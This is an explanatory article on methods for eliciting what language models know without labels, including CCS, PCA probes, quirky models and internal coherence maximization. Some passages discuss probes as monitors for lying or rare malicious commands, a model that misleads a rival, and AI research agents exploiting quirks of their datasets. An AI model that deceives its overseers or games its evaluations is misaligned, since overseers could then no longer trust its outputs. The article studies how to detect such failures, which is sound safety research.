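The next test used LIAR, a dataset of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, and needed no planted feature. Each statement is labeled for factual correctness and political stance, which are uncorrelated in this dataset. Canavan and colleagues used one prompt with the claim that a statement is left-wing and another with the claim that it is factually correct.

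When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method mostly tracked political leaning. When it asked about factual correctness, every method except ensembles that combined many PCA directions still tracked political leaning more closely than correctness. This was true even of the probe trained on labelled number comparisons, which have no political content.

A lack of knowledge may explain part of the difference. A reader can often guess a statement's leaning from its wording, but judging its accuracy requires facts that a small model may not have. A method applied to a model without those facts should score near chance on correctness, but these methods instead found a different property and reported it as truth.

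The same thing happened with Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except prompting with the model's own labels gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

Rewording a task therefore has a limited effect. In Farquhar's and Laurito's experiments, PCA did better with a template that warned against common myths. Here the prompt explicitly named the desired concept, but the method usually still found the more salient feature.

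### When most of the claims are correct

If every claim in the training set is correct, the mean subtraction in CCS and PCA should remove truth along with the answer word, as in the cluster of questions about mammals.

A simple model shows how quickly this happens. Let truth add t to an activation along some direction, with t = +1 for a true text and t = −1 for a false one. If a fraction q of the claims are correct, the average of t over the "Yes" texts is 2q − 1. The variance that remains after the subtraction is

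1 − (2q − 1)² = 4q(1 − q).

This equals 1 for a balanced set. It falls to 0.36 when 90% of the claims are correct, to about 0.04 at 99%, and to zero at 100%. The values are the same for the "No" texts. As the remaining variance shrinks, other features are more likely to dominate the probe.

Canavan and colleagues tested training sets with only correct or only incorrect solutions on GSM8K. Performance fell significantly when every solution was correct. When every solution was incorrect, CCS and PCA did about as well as on balanced data, or better. This difference is unexpected because the formula is symmetrical, so both kinds of training set should be equally bad.

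They call this surprising and do not explain it. Perhaps the model represents how wrong a solution is. It may represent correct solutions in much the same way, while incorrect ones range from a small slip to complete nonsense, and that variation would survive the subtraction. Nobody has tested this. Either way, the simple argument about averages predicts only half of the result.

In the forum version of their post, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues note that giving the "Yes" and "No" texts the same average makes it hard for a probe to learn to answer "no" to most questions. The scores average zero over the training set, whatever the set contains. A probe can therefore rank the claims well, and so get a high AUROC, but still put the line between true and false in the wrong place.

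For normative questions, people often disagree mainly about where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. A collection of everyday actions might be 90% acceptable by one standard and 60% by another. A method that centres its scores on the average action measures how acceptable each action is relative to the others in the collection.

Imbalance is less of a problem when labels are available. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that, with only one to ten examples of spam email, training on many more ordinary emails raised the best probes' AUROC by an average of 0.045 compared with balanced training. Canavan and colleagues mention that, without labels, a developer could rebalance the data by using a rough classifier to estimate which claims are correct, but they warn that the classifier could itself follow a misleading feature. Balance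 matters for safety because the failures a monitor looks for are usually rare. After training almost entirely on safe computer commands, no label-free method got above 0.75 AUROC at recognising malicious ones.

### Maths mixed with politics

The last challenge concerns questions with no definite answer, which Canavan and colleagues call "impossible tasks". They tested this by mixing GSM8K solutions with political claims. One item asks how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and the proposed answer calls that right fundamental to personal liberty.

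A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and political claims scores in between. To check this, Canavan and colleagues defined the relative confidence on maths. If G is the set of maths scores, P the set of political scores, and μ_G and μ_P their averages, then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets. Suppose half of the maths scores are +1 and half are −1:

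| Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| Half +2, half −2 | 20% |
| All +4 | 11% |

A value of 50% in the second row means that the scores for political claims and for maths are equally spread out. If the two averages are equal, 60% means that the standard deviation of the maths scores is only 22% larger than that of the political scores. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8.

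A low value can have different causes, as the last two rows show. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in a post about their work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that some methods had learned to tell maths from politics. They concede that mixing such different material is unrealistic and made the two easy to tell apart. Other methods treated political claims like ordinary factual ones. Prompting with the model's own labels marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

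Here the normative target is easy to see. The prompt ended with "I think this claim is" for both kinds of item and expressed no political preference, so anyone who used the output as a list of truths would be adopting a political position that came from the model.

For comparison, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels for the maths and a target of 0.5 for every political claim, and it produced the desired pattern. The researchers chose that neutral score, though, and someone who thinks some political claims are right would want a different score for those.

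### Ensembles and easy labels

When truth isn't the most salient feature, it may still be one of the next most salient, so Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading PCA directions. In one version, they added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the running total on more than half of the examples. This method favors whatever most of the probes have in common, which may well be political leaning.

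Another version weighted each probe by its performance on the easy number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task got about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance. Canavan and colleagues also trained single probes on the CCS loss for the hard task plus a supervised loss for the easy one. They hoped the unlabelled data would supply the relevant concepts and the easy labels would exclude the wrong ones.

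PCA ensembles avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments. A developer without labels could not have known in advance which dataset the ensemble would work on. Cluster normalization, the repair by Laurito and colleagues, did not appreciably help when the competing feature was the professor's opinion.

Research on easy-to-hard generalization outside this setting is also divided. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to sort six datasets into ten levels of difficulty. Models trained on one level did best on neighbouring levels, and on distant levels they could do worse than before training. But in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a small model solved 29.0% of fairly hard maths problems after training only on easier ones, compared with 24.9% after training on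 all levels. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) also found that training on easy problems improved results on hard ones with most training methods, though not with plain fine-tuning.

Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, often had little relation to how hard questions are for models. This matters because people choose the easy set by what they can label. More importantly, these studies measure whether skill carries over. They don't test whether labels on easy questions pick out truth rather than human belief, since the two normally agree on those questions.

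### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

More encouraging evidence comes from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. When the name Alice appeared in the prompt, the model learned to answer correctly. When the name was Bob, it learned to make a systematic error, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high. (This Alice is the reliable character, unlike the one in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues.)

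Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. They measured how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth each probe recovered:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is set by a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling by a probe trained on correct labels with Alice. The best probe, a logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. It still recovered 75% when it was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. So the models' activations contained the correct answer even when their output followed Bob.

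The probes had considerable help, however:

| Probe | Training questions | Use of correct labels | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Alice, easy | Training and choice of layer | 75% |
| CCS | Alice, easy | Sign and choice of layer | 54% |
| PCA | Alice, easy | Sign and choice of layer | 54% |
| CCS | All | Sign and choice of layer | 15% |
| PCA | All | Sign and choice of layer | 36% |

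Even the label-free probes in the second and third rows benefited from information about which questions the model would answer truthfully. When trained on all the data, as their inventors had intended, they lost most of their advantage. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. This fits the results of Canavan and colleagues, in which a probe does better when the competing feature is absent from its training data, but someone has to know enough to exclude that feature.

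The results also depend on the layer. Probes in the middle of the network usually followed the truth, while probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues note that their labels could not determine which of the two a probe would follow, because the correct answer to Alice's questions is also what the model will say.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates that ambiguity in a game where a model must tell an ally a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. In one model that always lied to the rival, a final-layer probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival conversations, so it ranked them almost perfectly in reverse, as a detector of the prescribed answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with truth labels, reached 1.000, so the bit was still readable. However, the prompt stated the bit outright,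 so this probe may only have found a copy of the input. It also had about twice as many training examples as the first. Most importantly, it needed labelled lies, which a developer doesn't have before catching the model lying.

Mallen and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. A model might always use a procedure that departs from the truth only on questions nobody can check, and no name in the prompt would reveal it. They also doubt that models hold, for every character they can imitate, a separate set of beliefs that can always be read.

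### Failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on label-free answers, models that might deliberately interfere with elicitation, consistency rules richer than those of CCS, or weak-to-strong methods, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Anthropic has since used AI agents to research weak-to-strong methods, with unsupervised elicitation as one of the baselines. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the agents' best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic's researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure. The researchers explained that the agents tend to exploit opportunities peculiar to the models and datasets they are given.

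In an experiment, researchers can find such a failure by using held-out labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that in the intended applications, such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice, an inadequate method might show no problems until it failed catastrophically.

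## Internal coherence maximization: labels chosen by a model's own expectations

A probe trained on activations can settle on any salient feature that satisfies the rule of opposites, even one unrelated to the question. Wen and colleagues tried to narrow the choice by also requiring that the model be able to predict each label from all the others. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of such labels using the model's predictions instead of its activations. The researchers then put these labels into a prompt as examples or fine-tune the model on them.

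### Scoring a set of labels

ICM relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Suppose a dataset D contains claims x₁, x₂ and so on, each with a label y of "True" or "False". To score one label, the algorithm fills the prompt with all the other labelled claims, adds the claim in question, and reads off the probability that the model gives to its label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

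P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims).

This sum is the mutual predictability of the set. It is zero if the model predicts every label with certainty, and negative otherwise. Random labels score low because the other examples do little to help the model predict the label of any particular claim.

However, a set with "True" everywhere can score very well, since a model that has just seen a hundred "True" labels will expect another one. To exclude such sets, ICM also counts contradictions:

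I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ),

where c is 1 if the labels of two claims contradict each other and 0 if they don't. The researcher decides what counts as a contradiction. For maths, Wen and colleagues used the rule that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be correct. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. The combined score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D),

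where α sets the weight of mutual predictability. It started at 50, and the researchers sometimes lowered it to speed up the search.

With α at 50, the penalty for a contradiction is mild. The double sum counts each contradictory pair twice, so one contradiction lowers U(D) by 2 points. A drop in the probability of a single label from 0.90 to about 0.865 has the same effect, because it lowers P(D) by 0.04. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U(D) still left many contradictions and added a separate step to repair them.

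### Four statements about harmlessness

The example about lying and hacking from the revised paper shows what the score can and cannot decide. It has four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. The reverse: honesty is more harmless.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. The reverse: writing correct code is more harmless.

As before, the rule of opposites leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. Wen and colleagues explain in words why the labelling that favours honesty and correct code scores highest. The hypothetical probabilities below make the reason clearer.

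The calculation uses only statements 2 and 4, because their labels determine those of statements 1 and 3. Suppose a nonsense word replaces "harmless" in all four statements. The model might still treat honesty and correct code as similar, and lying and hacking as similar, and so predict that both comparisons come out the same way, but it would have no basis for predicting which way. The middle columns of the table show this case, and the last two columns show what might happen when the word is "harmless".

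| Labels of statements 1–4 | Options that come out as "more …" | Nonsense word: probability | Nonsense word: P(D) | "Harmless": probability | "Harmless": P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | Honesty, correct code | 45% | −0.21 | 60% | −0.16 |
| True, False, True, False | Lying, hacking | 45% | −0.21 | 30% | −0.31 |
| False, True, True, False | Honesty, hacking | 5% | −4.61 | 5% | −4.51 |
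| True, False, False, True | Lying, correct code | 5% | −4.61 | 5% | −4.51 |

If statement 4 has the label "True", only the first and last rows are possible. Their probabilities are 60% and 5%, so the model gives the label "True" for statement 2 a probability of 0.60/0.65 = 0.92. The calculation for statement 4 is the same, and the logarithms of the two probabilities add up to the score of −0.16.

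With the nonsense word, the intended labelling and its exact inverse get the same score. Both are coherent, and both score far above the labellings that mix honesty with hacking or lying with correct code. The word "harmless" breaks the tie only because the model learned from its training text to associate that word with honesty and correct code. If the statements used "more harmful" instead, the 60% and the 30% might swap, and ICM would return the opposite labels under the same rule.

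People often describe small lies as harmless, and a base model trained mostly on novels about tactful families might have different associations that lead it to label statement 1 "True". ICM cannot correct this, because it searches for labels that fit the model's associations.

The calculation leaves out that, in the real algorithm, the prompt for statement 2 also contains statement 1 with its label, so the model could get the answer just by reversing that label. A model that did this perfectly would predict every label in all four consistent labellings with certainty, so all four would score zero. The joint probability of the whole set, 60% against 30% in the example, would still distinguish them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes mutual predictability as a stand-in for that joint probability that takes less computation. The approximation holds only under certain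 conditions.

### The search

A dataset of 2,000 claims has 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to score. ICM instead uses a procedure inspired by simulated annealing, a search technique that accepts many changes for the worse at the beginning and few towards the end. It works as follows:

1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that are logically related to labelled ones get about 100 times the usual chance.
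3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the current labels.
4. Repair any contradictions.
5. Keep the new set if U(D) has risen. If it has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep the new set with probability exp(Δ/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and declines with the number of steps n, following T = 10/(1 + 0.99 log n), with a minimum of 0.01. Suppose a new label has a probability of 0.9 and doesn't affect the predictions for the others. It adds log 0.9 = −0.105 to P(D), so the score falls by 5.3 points. At the first step, the algorithm accepts the label with a probability of 59%. By step 2,000, the temperature is about 1.2 and the chance of acceptance is about 1%. Late in the search, the algorithm will probably reject a new label unless it makes the other labels easier to predict.

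The repair step lets the algorithm revise earlier labels. In an example from the first version of the paper, Wen and colleagues start with "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" both labelled "True". The search then labels "5 + 5 = 10" as "True", which contradicts the label on "5 + 5 = 8". The algorithm tries the consistent ways to label the two conflicting claims and keeps the best. Labelling "5 + 5 = 10" true and "5 + 5 = 8" false fits better with "3 + 4 = 7", so the algorithm keeps those labels and corrects the original mistake.

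The result depends on how many random labels the search starts with. When Wen and colleagues labelled the whole dataset at random, the search often got stuck. With no initial labels, the model had too little context for the task and performed near chance.

"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also tests starting the search with eight labels that are all wrong. On TruthfulQA, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy dropped only moderately, which the paper explains by saying that the search gradually corrects a few bad labels. But those eight labels are also consistent with the inverse labelling, in which every label is flipped, and which can be just as coherent as the correct one. If only coherence with the existing labels mattered, the search should often have completed the inverse. The meaning of "True" and "False" in the prompt and the model's existing knowledge of the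 claims most likely steered it back towards the correct labels.

ICM has an advantage over CCS because its labels are words with a meaning, so nobody has to use a benchmark afterwards to choose the sign.

### Results on benchmarks

Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples for each of their three main tests. GSM8K (maths problems) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) are from the earlier experiments. Alpaca contains pairs of responses to users' requests, and the task is to judge which is more helpful and harmless. The table gives test accuracies in percent, and its last row covers guessing which blog post a man wrote. The GPT-4o column gives results for Llama models trained on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model.

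| Test | Trained on reference or human labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 (benchmark labels) | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (benchmark labels) | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (human labels) | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 (benchmark labels) | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

On the first two tests, ICM came within about a percentage point of training on the benchmark labels. Without examples or training, the same Llama models scored much lower, at 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca.

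In the Alpaca experiment, the human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test's reference answers are majority votes among four people. A single annotator's quirks add noise to the training labels, and voting averages out much of that noise in the reference answers. ICM's 68.0% therefore means that the model's labels were better training data for predicting a small group's majority vote than one person's labels were. It doesn't mean that the model understands helpfulness better than people do. The GSM8K reference labels contain some machine judgment, because Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the solutions' intermediate steps.

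ICM failed most clearly on a hidden preference for whichever poem in a pair mentioned the sun, where it did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues correctly explain that the preference is not salient to the model, but the score alone would not rule it out. "The sun poem is better" is a simple and perfectly consistent pattern, and a model that had seen a hundred examples of it could probably predict the next one. The search missed the pattern because it picks each new label according to what the model already finds probable. Even if it had found the pattern, "the sun poem is worse" would be equally predictable, and only the person with the preference could have chosen between them.

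### An assistant trained from one sentence

Wen and colleagues tested whether the method could replace human preference labels in training a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet (2025). They started with 5,000 pairs of outputs and the task description "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". The pretrained model labelled the pairs, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those labels to produce a reward model. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on production-grade human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on maths, programming and instruction-following tasks.

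The production examples were too long to fit into a single prompt, so this experiment used a different version of ICM. The model first labels all the pairs by itself. The algorithm then divides them into several parts, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all parts but one, and uses that copy to relabel the part it left out. Where labels contradict each other, the algorithm keeps the most confident one. After all parts have new labels, the procedure starts again. This version doesn't calculate U(D) or reject any labels. It amounts to repeated self-labelling with a consistency rule, so the assistant is not evidence that the original search is necessary.

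Wen and colleagues compared the assistants by having each respond to prompts from RewardBench, a test collection for reward models. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the responses. On average the two assistants did equally well. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and programming, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. Its scores also rose faster during training, about 2.5 times as fast on the chat prompts.

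The reward models themselves were less evenly matched. With 5,000 pairs, the human-supervised version based on Claude 4 Sonnet was more accurate on average. The biggest difference was on two difficult sets, where it reached 66% while most of the other reward models stayed close to chance. The label-free version beat a reward model trained on only 512 human labels by 6%, which is relevant in fields where labels are expensive.

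Nobody labelled a preference for the label-free assistant, but human choices still influenced what it learned, and others determined whether the experiment counted as a success:

- The task sentence names helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and gives no rule for cases where they conflict. If it had asked for the more entertaining output, the same algorithm would have trained a different assistant.
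- The base model supplies the meaning of those three words, including how much harmlessness is worth in helpfulness.
- The consistency function requires one output in each pair to be better. It leaves no room for a tie, or for the answer that it depends on the user.
- The scorer contains the developer's production standard for a good answer. It didn't train the assistant, but it produced the figures on which the claim of equal quality rests.

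The scorer deserves particular caution because it is from the same model family as the assistant. The higher safety score could mean that the pretrained model judges safety more reliably than the human labellers did, or that Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus learned similar ideas of safety from similar text. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Averaging is also a choice, since a developer who mostly needs a programming assistant would not consider the two equal.

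Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM together with a constitution written by people. For each principle, the model would label which of two responses follows it more closely, and those labels would train a reward model. People would still need to check that the model interprets the principles as intended, for example with help from other AI systems. In the shorter account on Anthropic's site, Wen and colleagues explain that they suggest this because the algorithm offers only limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

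ICM replaces thousands of small human judgments with one sentence, so the interpretation of that sentence matters much more. A developer with 5,000 human comparisons can at least look up how the labellers treated a harmless but useless answer, whereas a developer using ICM has to find that out from the model's labels.

### Whose opinions the prompt asks for

If the wording of the task determines the target, changing a name in the prompt should change the labels. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ran ICM separately for different personas, such as the people of Brazil or supporters of the Republican Party. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 70B to choose the labels, then gave those labels as examples to the instruction-tuned version and asked it to predict the group's answers to new questions.

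Examples with ICM's labels worked about as well as examples with the real survey answers. On questions from international opinion surveys in 13 countries, accuracy was 71.7% with ICM's labels and 71.2% with the real ones. On American survey questions, with Democrats, Republicans and Independents as the groups, it was 81.9% with ICM's labels and 81.0% with the real ones. In a test of which style of answer a type of user prefers, it was 78.7% and 79.2%.

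The algorithm and its settings were the same for every group, so the labels for Democrats and Republicans, for example, differed only because of the name in the prompt and what the base model associates with it. This is a legitimate way to predict what a group thinks. However, the reference answer is only the most common answer in the survey, so an assistant that adopts it as "the values of Turkey" treats a survey statistic as a normative standard, as with the Commonsense Norm Bank.

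Mahbub and colleagues also checked whether the labels' accuracy explains their usefulness. They changed ICM's labels at random until they had a set that was just as accurate but less coherent. On both opinion surveys, predictions with these labels were about eight percentage points worse, and on the international survey they were no better than predictions made without examples. Wen and colleagues had found a similar effect on their benchmarks, and suspected that ICM's labels agree better with the model's understanding of the task.

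An error in ICM's labels can matter more than a random one because it fits the pattern of the other labels, so the model can learn it along with everything else. A random error contradicts the examples around it and gives the model conflicting evidence. When the pattern is a stereotype of a country, a coherent set of labels will reproduce the stereotype. This problem may also explain why examples from ICM significantly improved predictions for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, who are less likely to share one consistent set of positions.

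The base model can also lack information about a group. Accuracy was lowest for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, so Mahbub and colleagues added four real survey answers for each, choosing the questions on which ICM's labels were least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. Indonesia reached 61% with the least certain questions and 54% with random ones, and Britain reached 76% and 61%.

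The researchers attribute the weak results to a lack of training text about these populations, which is plausible for Nigeria but hardly for Britain. The size of the gain is uncertain because the experiment used a single random seed and covered only three countries, which they had selected for their poor results. Still, it shows how little human input may be needed to move the target once someone knows that it is wrong, though finding that out required the survey answers.

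Results also depend on the base model. With OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, predictions were worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns ICM extracts from text are only a proxy for what people value and may misrepresent regions with little presence online.

### Simpler methods that come close

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated which parts of ICM produce its results. They compared it with simpler methods on the same datasets and measured how much of an accuracy gap each method closed. For prompting, the gap is the difference between accuracy with no examples and accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. For fine-tuning, it is the difference between the model's accuracy before fine-tuning and the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on the benchmark labels.

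The simplest method was to put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt. This closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset, and fine-tuning on the labels the model produced this way closed 62% to 96%. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples.

Random labels can show the model what the task looks like and which words to answer with, but not which responses are better. The model's idea of a better response must come from the words "helpful and harmless" and from its prior. For Alpaca, then, the task sentence almost completely determines the target, and searching over labels can add little.

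GSM8K was different. Random labels brought accuracy to at most about 61%, and correct labels to about 68%. Most of the remaining gap can be closed with bootstrapped prompting, in which the model's predictions from one round become the examples for the next. Shrivastava and colleagues used these steps:

1. Have the model label some of the training examples without any help.
2. Put eight of these in the prompt, half labelled "True" and half "False", and have the model label other training examples.
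3. Use 128 of the new labels as examples when testing the model.

When they also removed contradictions after each round, the method closed 83% to 100% of the gap when used with prompting and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped prompting, without the consistency rule, in their tests with misleading features. They note that its labels are about as accurate as ICM's and take much less computation to produce. The method's failures on their datasets are therefore relevant to ICM, although they did not run ICM itself.

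The balance of "True" and "False" in the second step is another assumption about the target. It suits benchmarks in which about half the claims are correct, but if a developer is looking for rare failures, it would mislead the model about how common they are.

Wen and colleagues regard mutual predictability as the most important part of ICM. Removing the consistency rule made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, although on Alpaca the search almost always gave every example the same label. In the forum discussion of their work, a researcher who supervised follow-up experiments was "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". The comparison by Shrivastava and colleagues doesn't fully settle the question of its importance because, as they point out, bootstrapping chooses new labels that fit the old ones, so it often increases mutual predictability without calculating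 it. Their results do show that the computationally intensive search is mostly unnecessary on these benchmarks.

Another participant in the same discussion, who had been replicating the method, attributed much of its success to the consistency rule and to "semantic anchors" such as the words "truthfulness" and "helpfulness". They also ran it on a collection of everyday moral dilemmas and asked the model to explain its labels. In the model's explanation, one group stood for restraint, self-care and keeping to principles, and the other for assertiveness, duty and taking risks for a moral end. This was one informal run, and a model's explanation of its own labels may be wrong. But if the explanation is roughly right, the method divided the dilemmas in a way that doesn't correspond to right and wrong. Alizadeh and colleagues later applied ICM to moral benchmarks more systematically.

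The good results also depend on small training sets. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues went from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on the benchmark labels gained around ten percentage points. The label-free methods they tested at this size, which did not include ICM, gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some fell to between 50% and 55%. They suggest that a long training run teaches the model something new, while a short one only brings out what it has already learned.

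### A consistency rule that contained the answers

The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. Wen and colleagues describe its consistency rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule they used was stricter and came from the benchmark labels. It required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their benchmark labels matched, and opposite labels if their benchmark labels differed.

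The paper's example is a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government. The dataset contains the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the benchmark counts all four as false. Under the paper's rule, at most one of them can be true, which leaves five of the 16 possible labellings, one with no true answer and four with one true answer. Under the rule based on benchmark labels, all four answers must have the same label, so only "all true" and "all false" remain.

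Suppose, again only for illustration, that the model gives London, Rome and Moscow a 2% chance each of being correct, because it knows that they are capitals. It is unsure about Saint Petersburg and gives it 70%. Treating the answers as independent, the labellings compare as follows:

| Labelling | Relative probability | Correct labels | Allowed by the rule in the paper | Allowed by the rule from the benchmark |
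|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Saint Petersburg true | 0.98³ × 0.70 = 0.66 | 3 of 4 | Yes | No |
| All false | 0.98³ × 0.30 = 0.28 | 4 of 4 | Yes | Yes |
| All true | 0.02³ × 0.70 = 0.000006 | 0 of 4 | No | Yes |

The paper's rule leaves the model's mistake about Saint Petersburg in place. The benchmark's rule uses the obvious answer about London to correct it, although the model has learned nothing about Saint Petersburg. Shrivastava and colleagues also mention that if all four answers are labelled "True" in a prompt, they contradict each other, and the model may assign that set a lower probability for this reason alone.

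Wen and colleagues worried that their results were too good to be true, so they reran the experiments from a file without labels, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code on a different model. But the file could still leak information about the labels if it recorded which answers belonged together.

The leak probably doesn't explain most of the 90.9%. Removing the consistency rule made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, and the fine-tuned model had to answer the test questions without the rule. But the figure can no longer count as the result of a label-free method. The leak also shows how a benchmark author's judgment can enter through a rule that looks like pure logic. On TruthfulQA, that judgment is about what counts as a misconception. With a moral dataset, the same kind of rule would pass on the author's view of which actions are equally acceptable.

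### Attempts to reproduce the search

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM with the published code and the original settings, which they confirmed with ICM's developers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search finished labelling 256 examples. On the blog posts, it rose to about 65%, then fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

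Stopping the search at its peak would give a much better result, but a researcher needs correct labels to find the peak. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore thought it unfair to report the best point. Reporting it would mean using the benchmark to choose among the labellings that the search passes through.

The amount of computation required makes further replication difficult. Every time the algorithm considers a label, it has to recalculate the predictions for all the labels it already has. Even if it accepted every label at the first attempt, 256 examples would require 1 + 2 + … + 256 = 32,896 runs of the model, and Wen and colleagues report an average of two to four attempts per example. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end graphics processors to label 256 examples with the larger Llama model. Bootstrapped prompting, using up to 128 examples, labelled 1,000 in about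 40 minutes.

They also found a stray space at the end of the original prompts. Llama models normally treat the space before a word as part of the word, so text that ends in a space is usually followed by a number. Given "The capital of France is" with an extra space at the end, the model continued with a distance from Spain in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved accuracy a little when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had randomly labelled examples. The space may therefore explain some of the original gap between plain prompting and ICM.

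## Eliciting moral judgments without moral labels

ICM's successes on maths and helpfulness led Alizadeh and colleagues to try it on moral judgments. They suspected that base models already have moral knowledge and only need help to show it. They were arguing against Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), who concluded in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that language models pick up very little morality unless someone teaches them explicitly. In that paper, Delphi, a model that predicts people's moral judgments, matched crowd workers' judgments 92.8% of the time, while GPT-3 without examples did so 60.2% of the time.

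### Four models and three sets of questions

The experiments used the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. Because ICM takes so much computation, they used samples of 2,024 yes-or-no statements from the Commonsense Norm Bank and 4,096 questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 scenarios introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). The third set had 8,094 statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 identities, such as "poor people have the right to own property".

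On the Norm Bank sample, the smaller Llama model by itself did little better than chance, and the larger one reached about 75%. ICM's labels agreed with the benchmark at least 81% of the time for all four models. The chat versions of the models did worse than this, even with many labelled examples in the prompt.

The gains on ETHICS were less even. The table gives percentage accuracies for the models whose figures Alizadeh and colleagues mention. Deontology is the ethics of duties. The utilitarian questions compare how pleasant two experiences are.

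| Part of ETHICS | Model | Base model alone | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama 8B | 65 | 86 |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral 7B | 67 | 96 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 8B | about 58 | 80 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 70B | under 80 | 94 |
| Utilitarian | Llama 8B | 52 | 60 |
| Utilitarian | Mistral 7B | 49 | 60 |
| Utilitarian | Llama 70B | 76 | 82 |

On the rights statements, base models made errors in 11.97% of cases, chat models in 9.85%, and ICM in 4.1%.

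Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels, and on Norm Bank it was slightly better for three of the four models. But according to the description of the baselines, fine-tuning on human labels started from chat models and fine-tuning on ICM's labels from base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. There were also few human labels. Delphi, which was trained on almost 400,000 labelled yes-or-no statements, got 98.0% of such statements right, while GPT-3 with 30 labelled examples got 82.2%. The models and samples differ, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that more labels can still improve accuracy a lot on this benchmark.

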